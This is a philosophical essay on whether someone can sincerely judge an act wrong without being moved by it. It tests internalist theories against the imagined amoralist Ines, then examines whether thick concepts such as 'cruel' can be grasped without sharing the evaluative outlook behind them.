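Suppose that in Ines's country the children of debtors have to work for the creditor until they have paid off the debt. Everybody approves, including the debtors. At twenty-five Ines decided this was wrong and campaigned against it for fifteen years without convincing anyone. Now she is fifty and runs a profitable vineyard, where debtors' children pick the grapes. When a student asks about her old campaign, she argues clearly and at length that the whole country is wrong. She feels no guilt and has no wish to change the law, herself or the student's mind. She argues only because she enjoys it, as she enjoys chess.

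Lenman counts many things as moral motivation. Someone who thinks swearing is wrong might try to swear less, urge others to stop, bring up her children not to swear, or vote for a party that opposes swearing. If Ines still hoped to convert the student, she would have some moral motivation, so she wouldn't be an amoralist.

Lenman's answer works if people in Ines's country also believe that nobody should suffer for another person's failings. She can then be pointing out that their own principles condemn what they do. But suppose they have no such principle and think that children inherit debts just as they inherit land. If Ines says that this is what is wrong with them, she is rejecting their code, which the atheist with his Bible isn't doing.

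Lenman concedes that his diagnosis covers only minor and local disagreements. If an amoralist's moral views were all very strange, he says, we would no longer know what she was talking about. He again draws a comparison with religious belief. If he told us that his own gods were a gang of malevolent tadpoles, we would understand him, but we would not if he offered this as an interpretation of St Paul. Similarly, he thinks we can make sense of much odder moral views in someone who cares about them than in someone who doesn't.

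This may be true of an amoralist with bizarre opinions, but we easily understand Ines when she says that the children never agreed to the loans and that the work ruins their health. This is no doubt partly because we agree with her, so perhaps she is quoting people like us. Hare's account allows this, since the standard may belong to "a certain kind of people not specified but well understood". But if Ines has never heard of a country without bonded children, she can only be quoting herself at twenty-five.

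### A judgment that outlasts the motive

Ines uses the same arguments at fifty that she used at forty, and she would say she hasn't changed her mind about anything. The obvious description is that her judgment stayed the same and she stopped caring. An internalist who thinks she no longer makes the judgment has to say she gave it up without noticing and without encountering any argument against it.

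Hare thinks this could happen because people with very settled standards may come to treat their value judgments increasingly as descriptions, until the judgments lose their evaluative force and the standard is "ossified". On this account, Ines now only reports what her old principles require. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds the process hard to understand. On Hare's theory a remark either prescribes or asserts, so it isn't clear what the intermediate stages could be, and having settled standards doesn't explain why anyone would lose the desire to act on them. Rønnow-Rasmussen suggests that Hare may mean that the desire weakens and finally disappears, and that a belief replaces it. An externalist will ask why the belief couldn't have existed alongside the desire from the start.

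The idea that Ines is quoting her younger self is also harder to defend if she goes on thinking about what is wrong. Suppose the government proposes to let creditors send the children abroad. Ines works out that this would be wrong for a reason that had never occurred to her, and the same reason convinces her that she was mistaken, at twenty-five, to accept bonded labour for adults. She is now correcting her old standard. An internalist could say that she is reporting what her old principles would have implied if she had made them consistent. But to find that out, she has to reason about what is wrong as any conscientious person would. The only remaining difference is that she doesn't care, and the two sides disagree about whether that keeps her conclusion from being a real moral judgment.

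Smith's comparison with colour doesn't help the internalist here. A painter who goes blind at fifty can still judge that blood is red, and it would be strange to say that she has lost the concept of red. If moral concepts depend on caring in the way that colour concepts depend on sight, Ines should still have her moral concepts after she stops caring. The comparison works much better for someone who has never cared about right and wrong.

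Lenman argues that losing motivation through listlessness does not refute internalism. If a listless woman still wants, however feebly, to do what she thinks she ought, or at least wants to want it, she is still motivated, because Lenman counts desires about one's own desires as motivation. If she doesn't, she is an amoralist of a special and perhaps temporary kind, and he thinks he has already dealt with amoralists. Ines has neither desire, so Lenman's answer to her case is only as strong as his claim that she is speaking in inverted commas.

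Milevski doubts that we could establish that someone has *no* motivation. People misreport their motives, and a strong motive may have little felt intensity. He borrows Mele's example of an upright psychiatrist who feels an intense urge to have sex with a patient but has a stronger, less intensely felt inclination not to. Psychologists usually measure motivation by how quickly, forcefully and persistently people act, but these measures can't detect a motive that never leads to action. So perhaps Ines is still faintly motivated. This reply is reasonable for any real person but less useful against an imagined one, because internalists claim that someone like Ines couldn't exist. And if faint motivation is so hard to detect, internalists can't claim to have found it in everyone who makes a moral judgment.

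### Whether the reply assumes what it should prove

Externalists object that the reply is circular. If the only reason to deny that Ruth makes a moral judgment is that she isn't motivated, the reply assumes internalism. Milevski is an internalist, but he agrees that the reply is circular if "moral judgement" simply means a judgment that comes with motivation.

Hare gives some grounds for the complaint. He admitted that he couldn't prove, or even make plausible, that people are speaking in inverted commas whenever they don't take their judgments to entail commands. So he made it true by definition that someone uses "I ought to do X" as a value judgment only if she recognizes that accepting it commits her to "Let me do X." Hare can define "value judgment" as he likes, but that leaves open whether Ruth makes a moral judgment in the ordinary sense.

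As Rønnow-Rasmussen notes, Hare's argument about guiding action doesn't seem to use this definition as a premise, so Hare has some independent support. That argument is weakest in its step from guiding action to entailing a command. John Searle observed that "Can you reach the salt?" often serves as a request, though nobody thinks that "can" has an imperative meaning. "You ought to do it" might similarly state a fact and, in the right setting, serve to tell someone what to do. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that Searle is assuming that ought-sentences state facts, which Hare denies. That is true, but Searle's example still shows that Hare can't infer what "ought" means just from the fact that we use it to direct people.

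Milevski tries to avoid the circle by starting from sincerity. He says that a sincere moral judgment requires mental assent to what one is saying, which externalists can accept. He then imagines that Peter persuades Michael that eating animal products is wrong. Michael says that the evidence convinces him but gives him no motivation to stop. Milevski thinks Michael takes conflicting attitudes to the same evidence. If the evidence is good enough for Michael to assent, either it must give him some motivation or he must admit that he doesn't really assent.

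An externalist won't accept this last step, because evidence that eating meat is wrong can support that belief whether or not Michael wants to avoid doing wrong. Milevski answers that externalists need independent grounds for thinking that assent without motivation is possible, and that they will struggle to find any because a complete lack of motivation is hard to establish. This difficulty is a reason to doubt the externalists' examples, but it doesn't support his claim about what evidence must do.

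A better answer to the charge of circularity is that Brink presented the amoralist as a refutation of internalism. To block a refutation, an internalist needs only a coherent alternative description of the case, not proof that it is correct. Ruth's neighbours do think that people should give to famine relief, so the inverted-commas reading is a coherent description of her. It blocks the refutation, though it gives nobody a reason to become an internalist. The alternative description of Ines is so strained that an internalist would need some independent reason to accept it.

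Smith has since softened his position. In 1994 he argued that philosophers who analysed moral concepts differently from him must be wrong about the concepts they themselves used. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he no longer thinks he has to say this, because ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined. He still holds that moral judgment and motivation are necessarily connected in some way. But if ordinary concepts do vary, some people may use "wrong" in a sense that doesn't require the speaker to care, and Ines can judge that her country is wrong in that sense.

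## The view that the amoralist is irrational or an exception

An amoralist like Ines is a problem only for internalists who think that every moral judgment comes with some motivation. Most internalists now accept that someone can judge an act wrong and not care, but they think such a person must be irrational or unwell, or must live among people who do care.

### Smith's practicality requirement

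Michael Smith holds that anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. He calls this the practicality requirement. He supports it by arguing that externalists attribute the wrong motive to good people, and he also derives it from an account of what "right" means.

*Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation* (Kauppinen 2013) summarizes this account, on which a person ought to do what her ideal advisor would want her to do. The advisor is the same person, but she knows all the relevant facts and has coherent desires. She advises the actual person, taking that person's weaknesses into account. A recovering alcoholic's advisor might be able to stop after one glass, but she knows the alcoholic can't, so she wants her to stay away from a party where alcohol is served.

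Applied to Ruth, the derivation goes like this:

1. Ruth judges that giving is right.
2. So she believes that, if she were fully informed and coherent, she would want herself to give.
3. If she has no desire to give, her desires clash with what she believes she would want for herself.
4. Practical rationality includes a tendency to remove such clashes.
5. So Ruth either comes to have some desire to give or is practically irrational.

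This lets Smith keep something close to all three claims that seemed to conflict. Ruth's judgment is a belief, and it motivates her only together with a general tendency toward coherence. But every rational person has that tendency, so the judgment motivates every rational person who makes it.

The argument works well for the depressed woman, who may say herself that she would want to help if she were thinking clearly. It is harder to apply to Ruth. If she agrees that she would want to give after thinking everything through, Smith can call her irrational. If she says she wouldn't, he has to conclude that she doesn't really judge that giving is right, and he is back to saying that amoralists try to make moral judgments and fail.

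Mark van Roojen argues that an amoralist could be perfectly rational even if rightness is what reason requires. People can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains H₂O, even though water is H₂O. Similarly, someone might believe that an act is right without being in a position to see that reason requires it. Smith can answer that, unlike the chemistry of water, the link between rightness and reason is implicit in the way competent speakers use moral words. Kauppinen thinks this is true only of people who have a firm grasp of moral concepts. Others have what he calls opaque moral beliefs, much as a child might believe that a ball is spherical but draw few of the conclusions that follow. These people can be amoralists without being irrational. But Ines, who argues about right and wrong better than anyone around her, doesn't seem to have such a limited grasp of moral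 concepts.

### Why fully rational people have to agree

So far Ruth's judgment has concerned only her own advisor. Smith, however, says that an act is right only if *all* fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. He adds this condition to explain how people can disagree about what is right. If a neighbour says it wouldn't be right for Ruth to give, Smith thinks the two are obviously contradicting each other. They wouldn't be if Ruth were talking only about what her own advisor wants and the neighbour only about what his advisor wants.

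This commits Smith to the bold claim that people who start with very different desires would, if they were fully informed and coherent, come to have the same desires about what anyone should do in Ruth's position. If they wouldn't, nothing is right in his sense, and everybody who calls an act right is mistaken. Smith doesn't claim to have proved that they would converge, but he takes encouragement from the agreement people have already reached through argument, for instance about slavery.

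A single fully informed and coherent person who remained unmoved would refute the convergence claim. A well-known candidate is Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, later taken up by Sharon Street, who wants above all to torture people. Suppose Ruth is another. She learns everything there is to know about famine, removes every conflict among her desires, and still doesn't want herself or anyone like her to give. Then not all fully rational people want such giving, so on Smith's analysis giving isn't right.

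The practicality requirement could survive this, because it concerns anyone who *believes* that an act is right, and people might go on believing this falsely. It fails only if the fully informed Ruth also still judges that giving is right. Smith has to say that she can't judge this, since she knows from her own case that fully rational people don't all want to give. But she might well say, "I've thought of everything, it's still the right thing to do, and I still don't care." If we can understand this as a moral judgment, then "right" doesn't mean what Smith thinks it means. He could insist that she must be irrational in some way we haven't noticed, but if the only sign of this is that she doesn't care about doing right, he has built moral concern into his definition of rationality.

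### Normal conditions

Other internalists appeal to psychological normality instead of rationality. They hold that moral judgments necessarily motivate people who are psychologically normal. Eggers counts this view among the most popular, and James Dreier and Simon Blackburn have both defended versions of it.

In *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990), Dreier uses a theory of meaning to explain the link between judgment and motivation. He thinks moral words work somewhat like "this" and "that". A speaker's moral attitudes settle what "right" refers to when she uses it, just as pointing settles what "that" refers to. Someone with no such attitudes would be like a person who says "that one" without pointing at anything. Dreier can make an exception for the depressed woman by appealing to normal conditions, since she has the relevant attitudes whenever she is well.

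It is hard to define "normal" without making the claim trivial. Suppose someone says that, in normal conditions, people who believe there is cake in the kitchen are motivated to go there. This is true if normal conditions include wanting cake, but then we learn nothing special about beliefs about cake. Similarly, if psychologically normal people are by definition people who care about right and wrong, any externalist can agree that moral judgments motivate them. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Internalists Beware* (2013), therefore set two limits on the definition of "normal". It must not exclude most of the cases in which moral judgments do motivate people, and it must not be one that would guarantee motivation even if externalists were right about what moral judgments are.

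If "normal" means "usual", the claim isn't trivial, but it would be false if most people became as cynical as Patrick, since he would then be normal. If "normal" means "free of mental disorder", the depressed woman is an exception, but Patrick and Ines seem mentally healthy. An internalist could call them abnormal too, but apparently only because they don't care. Virtue is an even worse condition, since being moved by moral judgments is part of being virtuous. Smith's condition has an advantage here because he can describe coherence without mentioning morality.

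### A whole society of amoralists

Communal internalists hold that moral judgments must motivate people in the judge's community, but not necessarily the judge herself. They can therefore accept that Ines is as healthy and rational as she seems. Her neighbours all disagree with her and approve of bonded labour, but their own moral judgments motivate them, so hers still count as moral judgments.

Tresan (2008), in *Metaethical Internalism*, compares moral beliefs with money. There couldn't be money without a practice of buying and selling, but a banknote that a shopkeeper frames instead of spending is still money. Blackburn similarly concedes that people can be completely unconcerned about their duties, but he thinks such people can exist only where other people's talk of duty expresses concern. He concludes that "externalists can have individual cases, but internalism wins the war".

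To test this, we have to imagine a society in which nobody cares. Dreier describes a community of "Sadists", who are like us except that they are repelled by the things we call right, such as helping and honesty. They have a word that they apply to these things, but intuitively they don't use it to express the belief that helping is right. Tresan notes that this doesn't quite establish internalism, since the Sadists aren't indifferent. Perhaps believing that something is right only rules out being repelled by it, though he thinks this unlikely. Lenman's planet Amorality, where scholars publish moral facts that nobody heeds, is a better test, and it seems much stranger than Ines.

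Even if the scholars on Amorality have no moral beliefs, Tresan's view allows them to believe exactly what we believe. If everyone stopped trading, the notes in a drawer would no longer be money, but the paper would be the same. Similarly, someone in a society of indifferent people could grasp the whole content of a moral belief without caring, but we wouldn't call her belief a moral one. Oddly, if Ines's neighbours gradually became as indifferent as she is, her belief about the children would at some point stop being a moral belief, although nothing in her own mind had changed. Tresan accepts that moral beliefs are only contingently moral. He compares them to the car in a driveway, which could have existed without being a car if its parts had come together by chance in a world without minds.

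Communal internalism is easy to accept but doesn't settle much, because a realist like Brink can adopt it without changing his theory of moral facts or moral beliefs. He can treat it as a claim about when we apply the phrase "moral belief". Tresan recommends that realists do this.

### Whether we might all be amoralists

Björnsson and Francén Olinder, who used to share the internalist intuition, ask us to suppose that our own society is a society of amoralists. On their cynical hypothesis, no moral judgment has ever moved anyone in the way internalists suppose. Human beings evolved to keep track of which acts help or harm cooperation, and to dislike and punish other people's wrongdoing, but they acquired only a desire not to look bad, rather than a direct desire to avoid wrongdoing themselves. Because people are more convincing when they believe their own stories, they also came to think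 that they act for moral reasons.

The desire to think of oneself as decent could make people behave quite well. When a wrong act would benefit them, they do it only if they can find a way to keep that view of themselves. Björnsson and Francén Olinder illustrate how people manage this with an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues, who asked participants to divide a rewarding task and a boring one between themselves and another person, and let them flip a coin in private to decide. Of those who didn't use the coin, 90% gave themselves the rewarding task, and so did 90% of those who said they had flipped it. In a later experiment, participants faced a mirror, and only half of those who tossed the coin ended up with the better task.

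On this hypothesis, amoralists don't have to behave like Ruth. They may reliably do what they judge to be right, but for the wrong reasons. An internalist who requires only some motive can accept that such people exist, but Björnsson and Francén Olinder think most internalists have wanted the motive to have a moral source.

Björnsson and Francén Olinder think the cynical hypothesis is probably false. They claim only that if it were true, we shouldn't conclude that nobody has ever judged anything to be wrong. When people discovered that supposed witches had no magical powers, they concluded that there were no witches, since magic was the point of calling someone a witch. Our interest in what people judge to be wrong doesn't depend in this way on the purity of their motives. We would still want to know who condemns what, on what grounds, and how this affects their behaviour. If this is right,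 a whole society could make moral judgments without any moral motivation, which would refute communal and conditional internalism as well as simple internalism.

They also use an example from Saul Kripke to explain why imaginary planets mislead us. If explorers found reptiles in a remote jungle that looked just like tigers, we would say that these weren't tigers. But if biologists discovered that all the animals we have ever called tigers are reptiles, we would say that tigers are reptiles. Similarly, we assume that our own moral judgments move us, so the judgments made on Amorality seem too different from ours to count as moral. If we imagine that our own judgments have never moved us either, that difference disappears.

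This argument leaves room for an internalism that rests on evidence. If our moral judgments in fact involve caring, we may decide that a judgment made without caring isn't a moral judgment, just as nothing is water unless it is H₂O. But philosophers would have to discover that our moral judgments involve caring rather than assume it.

An internalist who already has a theory of moral judgment can resist the argument from the cynical hypothesis. If judging an act wrong means being against it in a way that moves one to avoid it, then the people in the hypothesis never judge anything wrong, however sincere they sound. So the hypothesis can't refute internalism unless that theory is false. This seems correct, but if the hypothesis turned out to be true, the internalist would have to say that no abolitionist ever thought slavery wrong.

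Another reply starts from Stephen Darwall's argument that we can't properly blame someone for an act while admitting that she had no decisive reason to avoid it. If Ruth thinks she would deserve blame for keeping the money, she is committed to thinking that, all things considered, she must give it away, and it would be irrational to think this and be unmoved. If she gives only to impress her friends, and regards their admiration as a minor consideration, she still isn't fully rational, because she is ignoring the reason she accepts as decisive. On this argument, at least some of the people in the cynical hypothesis do make moral judgments but are irrational. However, the argument relies heavily on Darwall's premise. Ruth might think that decent people would be right to resent her, yet deny that this gives her any reason to act differently.

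### Feeling that an act is wrong and believing it

Kauppinen suspects that internalists and externalists have been thinking of different mental states. He begins with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Moral appearances can conflict with beliefs in the same way. For example, a utilitarian may believe that a doctor should secretly kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five, even though the killing still seems wrong to the utilitarian.

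When an act seems right or wrong to someone, Kauppinen calls that an intuition, and he argues that intuitions consist of emotions, such as anger or guilt. Intuitions therefore motivate people by themselves, even against their beliefs. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, the escaped slave he is travelling with, but finds that he can't. Kauppinen thinks this is because turning Jim in doesn't seem right to Huck. Moral beliefs, by contrast, can come from an argument or from someone else's testimony, without any feeling.

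On this view, belief and motivation usually go together because they often have a common cause. Suppose Ruth's brother sees a photograph of a starving child and feels that it is wrong to keep all his salary. That feeling leads him to believe that he should give and makes him want to. Ruth, who was persuaded by an argument, may have only the belief. Ines presumably had both at twenty-five and has kept only the belief. This describes her much more naturally than Hare's view does, on which her judgment has turned into a report.

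The claim that intuitions always motivate is less informative than it looks, because Kauppinen redescribes apparent counterexamples to fit it. He considers the objection that people can have intuitions about another trolley problem without feeling anything. He answers that they have either a calm emotion or only an "intuitive attraction", an inclination to judge that derives from their feelings about other cases. If it seemed to someone with no moral feelings that murder is worse than lying, Kauppinen would call this a social intuition, a sense of what other people would disapprove of. This is close to Hare's inverted-commas account of moral judgments, applied to intuitions.

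### Whether internalists conceded too much

A few philosophers think all these qualifications are unnecessary. Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, argues that nobody has yet produced a counterexample to the simple view that moral judgments always motivate to some extent. A counterexample would be a person who understands moral concepts and judges sincerely, but has no motivation to act on the judgment. Ordinary weakness of will doesn't qualify, because it leaves some motivation. Externalists can describe a more extreme weakness that removes all motivation, but Milevski objects that merely asserting that this happens amounts to asserting externalism.

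Milevski doesn't rule out counterexamples to internalism in advance. Some philosophers and scientists thought that pain was unpleasant by definition, but people with a rare condition called pain asymbolia feel pain and don't mind it. Some even smile or laugh when doctors test them. Evidence might one day refute internalism in a similar way, but Milevski thinks it hasn't so far.

He follows Cholbi in suggesting that a depressed woman may still be motivated to help her uncle but fail to act because some other state is stronger, such as a belief that nothing she does makes any difference. The same reply could also apply to rage and grief. He also doubts that depression is a form of practical irrationality, since there is some evidence that depressed people see their situations more accurately than others do. If he is right, Smith can't explain the depressed woman as an irrational exception.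 But accurate beliefs aren't enough for rationality in Smith's sense, because a woman can see her situation clearly and still lack the desires she believes she would have if she were fully informed and coherent.

Eggers adapts a case from Hume in which even the faintest motive would affect a person's choice. A man who thinks that lying is wrong has to choose between a world where people are honest and one where they often lie. He won't live in either, and nobody will know what he chose. He feels no compassion and has no prior desire to do right. An externalist seems committed to saying that he has no basis for choosing. Eggers finds it more plausible that he will choose the honest world, because no other motive competes with his judgment.

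To test what the simple view implies, suppose that Ines could free every bonded child in a distant country by pressing the left of two buttons, and that pressing the other would do nothing. If she would choose the left one because freeing the children is right, she still cares a little and isn't an amoralist. But we can easily imagine her tossing a coin to decide, and then explaining, correctly and at length, why pressing the left button was right.

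The different kinds of internalist would describe Ines at fifty as follows.

| View | Whether she judges bonded labour wrong | Why she doesn't act |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's practicality requirement | Only if she believes that fully rational people would all want the children freed | She is irrational |
| Normal conditions | Only if her psychology is abnormal | The abnormality blocks her motivation |
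| Communal internalism (Tresan) | Yes, because her neighbours are moved by their moral judgments | She lacks a motive that most of them have |
| Two mental states (Kauppinen) | Yes | She has kept the belief and lost the feeling |
| Unconditional internalism (Milevski, Eggers) | Only if she is still faintly motivated | Other motives are stronger |

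## Whether someone can grasp "cruel" or "brave" without sharing the outlook

Ines calls bonded labour cruel as well as wrong, and she thinks her younger self was brave to campaign against it. Philosophers call cruelty and bravery thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate an act. Right, wrong, good and bad are thin concepts, which evaluate an act but barely describe it.

Thick concepts suggest a new argument against the amoralist. Suppose nobody can tell which acts are cruel without caring about the things that make them cruel. Then Ines and Ruth can't fully know the moral facts, and their indifference is partly a kind of ignorance. This would also strengthen Smith's comparison with the blind woman who uses colour words reliably, because we could then name something Ruth doesn't know.

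John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) makes it attractive to think that grasping "cruel" or "brave" requires sharing the outlook. McDowell says that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of her, and that this sensitivity gives her knowledge. What she knows is also her reason for acting, whereas a lioness defends her cubs by instinct. If this sensitivity consists partly in caring, someone who doesn't care lacks a way of knowing what situations require, as well as a motive.

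### McDowell's argument and the shape of cruelty

McDowell's best-known argument about thick concepts comes from a 1981 paper, *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*. He was attacking noncognitivists who think that calling an act cruel involves two separable things, noticing some neutral fact about the act and having an attitude towards that fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

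1. If a thick concept can be separated into a neutral description and an attitude, and the description covers exactly the same things as the concept, then someone could learn what the concept applies to from the description alone.
2. She could then predict how people would apply the concept to new cases without understanding why they admire or condemn the things it covers.
3. Nobody could do that.
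4. So thick concepts can't be separated in this way.

The third step relies on a claim philosophers call shapelessness. McDowell accepts that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other respect. But he points out that cruel acts might have nothing in common that we could describe without using the idea of cruelty or some other evaluation. A list of cruel acts described in neutral terms might show no pattern, however long it was.

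Hilary Putnam, whom Elstein and Hurka (2009) quote in *From Thick to Thin*, gives two counterexamples to defining a cruel act as one that causes great pain. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain but weren't normally being cruel. And someone who debauches a young person to stop him from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain.

Kirchin (2017) gives a more everyday example in *Thick Evaluation*. It might be cruel to refuse chocolate to a small child who desperately wants it, but kind if the refusal protects her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to let her have the chocolate. We could add an exception to our definition for each new case, but we might never run out.

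An anthropologist might follow a member of some community around and write down the neutral features of every act he calls cruel. After a month she would have a long list of combinations of features. If she then saw an act with one of these combinations and a feature she hadn't met before, she would call it cruel based on her list, while everyone in the community could see that it was kind. They know how the new feature relates to cruelty, and her list doesn't include that.

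These cases show that short definitions fail, but it is harder to show that every neutral definition must fail. Kirchin, who sympathizes with McDowell's conclusion, points out that if there were only 20,005 ways of being kind, a patient outsider could list them all. The argument therefore works only if there are infinitely many, and Kirchin finds no reason to believe this except the conviction that neutral terms can't capture kindness, which the argument was supposed to establish. He concludes only that thick concepts *could* be shapeless. Väyrynen replies in *Shapelessness in Context* that this may be true for all he knows, "but by the same token it is false for all I know".

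Väyrynen also doubts that shapelessness has much to do with values. The physical states that amount to believing something may have nothing in common that we could describe without psychological terms. If so, belief is shapeless too, but nobody concludes that we have to approve of beliefs to know what they are.

### Williams's observer

Even if cruelty is shapeless, McDowell's argument doesn't show that Ines has to care about it. He says that an outsider might predict how a community will use its concept without sharing the community's admiration, and that "there need be no difficulty about that". But he thinks the outsider can't do this "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". So Ines has to grasp the community's point of view without having to adopt it.

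Chess illustrates the difference between understanding an aim and sharing it. Blunders probably have no common pattern on the board, since giving up a queen can be disastrous in one game and brilliant in another. To recognize a blunder, one has to know that players aim to win. But a spectator who doesn't care who wins can still recognize one, and so can a woman who is trying to lose to her nephew.

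Bernard Williams made this distinction central to the debate in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He says that thick concepts are both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". Whether someone is a coward depends on what he did, and calling him a coward often gives people a reason to do something, such as not relying on him. Like McDowell, Williams thinks there may be no neutral concept that applies to exactly the same people as "coward" does. An observer who wants to follow a community's use of such a concept "has to grasp imaginatively its evaluative point". He can then anticipate what people will say and even join their discussions without sharing their values, much as a historian can follow a dispute about witchcraft without believing in witches.

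Williams also thinks that the observer can recognize truths that he can't state in his own voice. He imagines a school where only members may properly use "Weeds", the slang name of a building. An outsider shouldn't say "Robertson is at Weeds", but he can report that Smith said so and add that what Smith said is true. Thick concepts are a more complicated case, because the observer may have no word of his own for what the locals are talking about, but he can still understand their word and accept that they apply it correctly.

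Perhaps, then, Ruth is an observer in her own society. This sounds like Hare's view that she speaks in inverted commas, except that Williams's observer can know both what other people call cruel and that what they say is true.

Ines is only partly like Williams's observer. He doesn't accept the locals' concept as a good way of assessing people, and it doesn't guide what he does. Someone who rejects traditional sexual morality might understand "chaste" in this way and refuse to use it. Ines has no such objection to the concept of cruelty. She thinks "cruelty" is exactly the right word for what happens in her vineyard and uses it without reservation, though the concept doesn't guide what she does. The observer's reluctance to speak in his own voice therefore gives us no reason to think that she can't speak in hers.

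Williams also thinks that people who begin to ask whether their traditional concepts are good ones often stop using them, and so lose the knowledge they used to express with them. He concludes that "reflection can destroy knowledge". This seems to count against Ines, who might similarly have lost her knowledge of cruelty when she stopped caring. But the people Williams describes lose a concept because they have come to doubt it, and Ines has no doubts about hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether such people lose the concept at all, since they might keep it and drop only the evaluation that used to go with it.

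### How much an observer has to care about

Grasping an outlook one doesn't share may require having some values of one's own. Kirchin imagines a community with a concept, "schmaboo", that resembles our concept of taboo but doesn't apply after dark and covers only the activities of physically disabled people. An anthropologist who found the concept appalling could still work out how to use it, because she has her own ideas of taboo, blame and limits, and can pretend for a while to see things as the community does. Kirchin doubts that she could do this if she put aside all her own evaluations and had only concepts like "table" and "left".

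Ines easily meets this requirement. She remembers what it was like to be outraged by bonded labour. Ruth may never have cared about strangers, but she has projects that matter to her, and she presumably knows what it is to dread pain or resent an insult. That lets her imagine minding when these things happen to someone else. A creature that had never minded anything might be unable to grasp cruelty, but Ruth and Ines aren't like that.

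People can also know a lot about cruelty for bad reasons. A school bully who always finds the most hurtful thing to say about a classmate's stammer understands well what would be cruel. He cares about his victim's feelings in one sense, since he wants to hurt them, but this isn't the kind of caring an internalist has in mind.

McDowell might answer that the bully knows what will hurt but, unlike a kind person, doesn't see the boy's distress as requiring anything of him. If seeing a requirement is defined as being moved by it, this answer can't show that moral knowledge depends on caring. Without that definition, the bully may see the requirement and enjoy defying it.

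Caring might matter to knowledge in a more modest way. A kind host notices that a guest has gone quiet without having to look for signs of unhappiness, while an indifferent host may notice only if someone points it out. Ruth probably misses many such things, so she may be less reliable than a kind person. That is a reason to expect gaps in her knowledge, but it doesn't show that there is any moral fact she couldn't learn.

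### Separating the description from the attitude

Hare and Simon Blackburn hold the kind of view that McDowell attacked. On Hare's account, a thick word has a descriptive meaning that determines what it applies to, and usually also expresses an evaluation. Blackburn gives a moral reason for separating the description from the evaluation. He says that people who call adult women "cute" are responding with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To criticize them, we need to be able to agree that a woman looks like that but deny that this is a reason to admire her.

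Kirchin replies that we don't have to separate the word into two parts to criticize people who use it. We can say, for instance, that their way of seeing women is unkind or harmful. This seems right, and Blackburn would have to use evaluative words of his own to explain why the admiration is misplaced.

If Hare and Blackburn are right, Ruth can know exactly which acts are cruel. She needs only the descriptive part of the concept. The rest is an attitude, so she misses no fact by lacking it. Hare allows that someone might enjoy an act's cruelty and say that it was "just what made it such fun". So noncognitivists, who deny that Ruth can judge an act wrong without being moved, can easily accept that she correctly calls it cruel.

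In 1958 Philippa Foot gave a different argument that would also help Ruth. She claimed that if an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect, nobody can consistently deny that it is rude, and that calling it rude is an evaluation. Ruth could then reach an evaluative conclusion from plain facts without caring about manners. The usual reply is that, by the same reasoning, anyone who notices an overt sexual display would have to condemn it as lewd, and plenty of people see nothing wrong with such displays.

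### Putting the evaluation back into "good" and "bad"

Elstein and Hurka agree with McDowell that an outsider can't learn what thick words apply to without considering any evaluations. But they argue that we can still analyse these words into descriptions and thin concepts. McDowell assumed that the descriptive part of such an analysis would have to determine by itself what the word applies to, while they think that evaluation can help determine this.

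They propose two kinds of analysis, one of which leaves the description incomplete. On this analysis, a "just" distribution is, roughly, one that is good because of something about how it divides things up. The fact that generous people brought it about therefore can't be what makes it just. But the analysis doesn't specify whether a just distribution gives everyone an equal share or rewards merit. To settle that, one has to decide which feature makes distributions good.

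The other kind of analysis includes a second evaluation in the description. An act is brave, roughly, if it is good because the agent accepts harm or risk for the sake of something good enough to outweigh it. The Spartans at Thermopylae were brave because Greek civilization was worth more than their lives. Someone who resists a robber who demands "a nickel or your life" is only foolhardy. Cruelty involves causing something bad out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. This explains both of Putnam's cases. The surgeons neither desired the pain they caused nor were indifferent to it, and wasting a great talent is bad even if it doesn't hurt.

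Elstein and Hurka reject as implausible the objection that we can't tell which goals are good in the way that matters to bravery until we know which acts are brave. If Greek civilization was worth defending in war, it was also worth promoting in peacetime, when nobody needed to be brave.

On Elstein and Hurka's account, Ines can predict what her neighbours will call cruel if she knows what they think is bad for people. To know what *is* cruel, she has to know what is bad for people, and she seems to know that too. An internalist could say that she can't really judge anything bad unless it moves her. But that is the old dispute about thin concepts, so if Elstein and Hurka are right, thick concepts add no further difficulty for her.

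### Whether "cruel" means anything bad

Väyrynen goes further and denies that the condemnation is part of what "cruel" means. On his pragmatic account, speakers convey the overall evaluation by using the thick word. His evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, comes from words that some people find objectionable. Someone who sees nothing admirable in sexual restraint will be reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", and just as reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask whether she is. This would be odd if the word's meaning included approval, because a person who denies that Isolde is chaste, or asks whether she is, isn't saying that she has any admirable quality, just as someone who asks whether she is rich isn't suggesting that she has money. Väyrynen's explanation is that people convey the approval just by choosing the word.

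Speakers can also cancel the evaluation. They can call Isolde chaste and leave open whether chastity is a good thing. A visitor who enjoyed this year's carnival can still complain that it wasn't lewd and hope that next year's will be.

However, it sounds contradictory to say that mocking an insecure person for fun is cruel but not bad in any way. Brent Kyle offers another explanation of the reluctance to use "chaste". People often take "she isn't happy" to mean that she is unhappy, and they may similarly take "she isn't chaste" to mean that she is unchaste, which is a criticism. Asking whether she is chaste suggests that she might be, and someone who thinks restraint isn't admirable may believe that nobody is. Kyle uses two explanations where Väyrynen uses one, but that doesn't make Kyle's account wrong. The evidence is also clearer for "chaste" than for "cruel", since many people reject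 the values behind "chaste" but hardly anyone objects to condemning cruelty.

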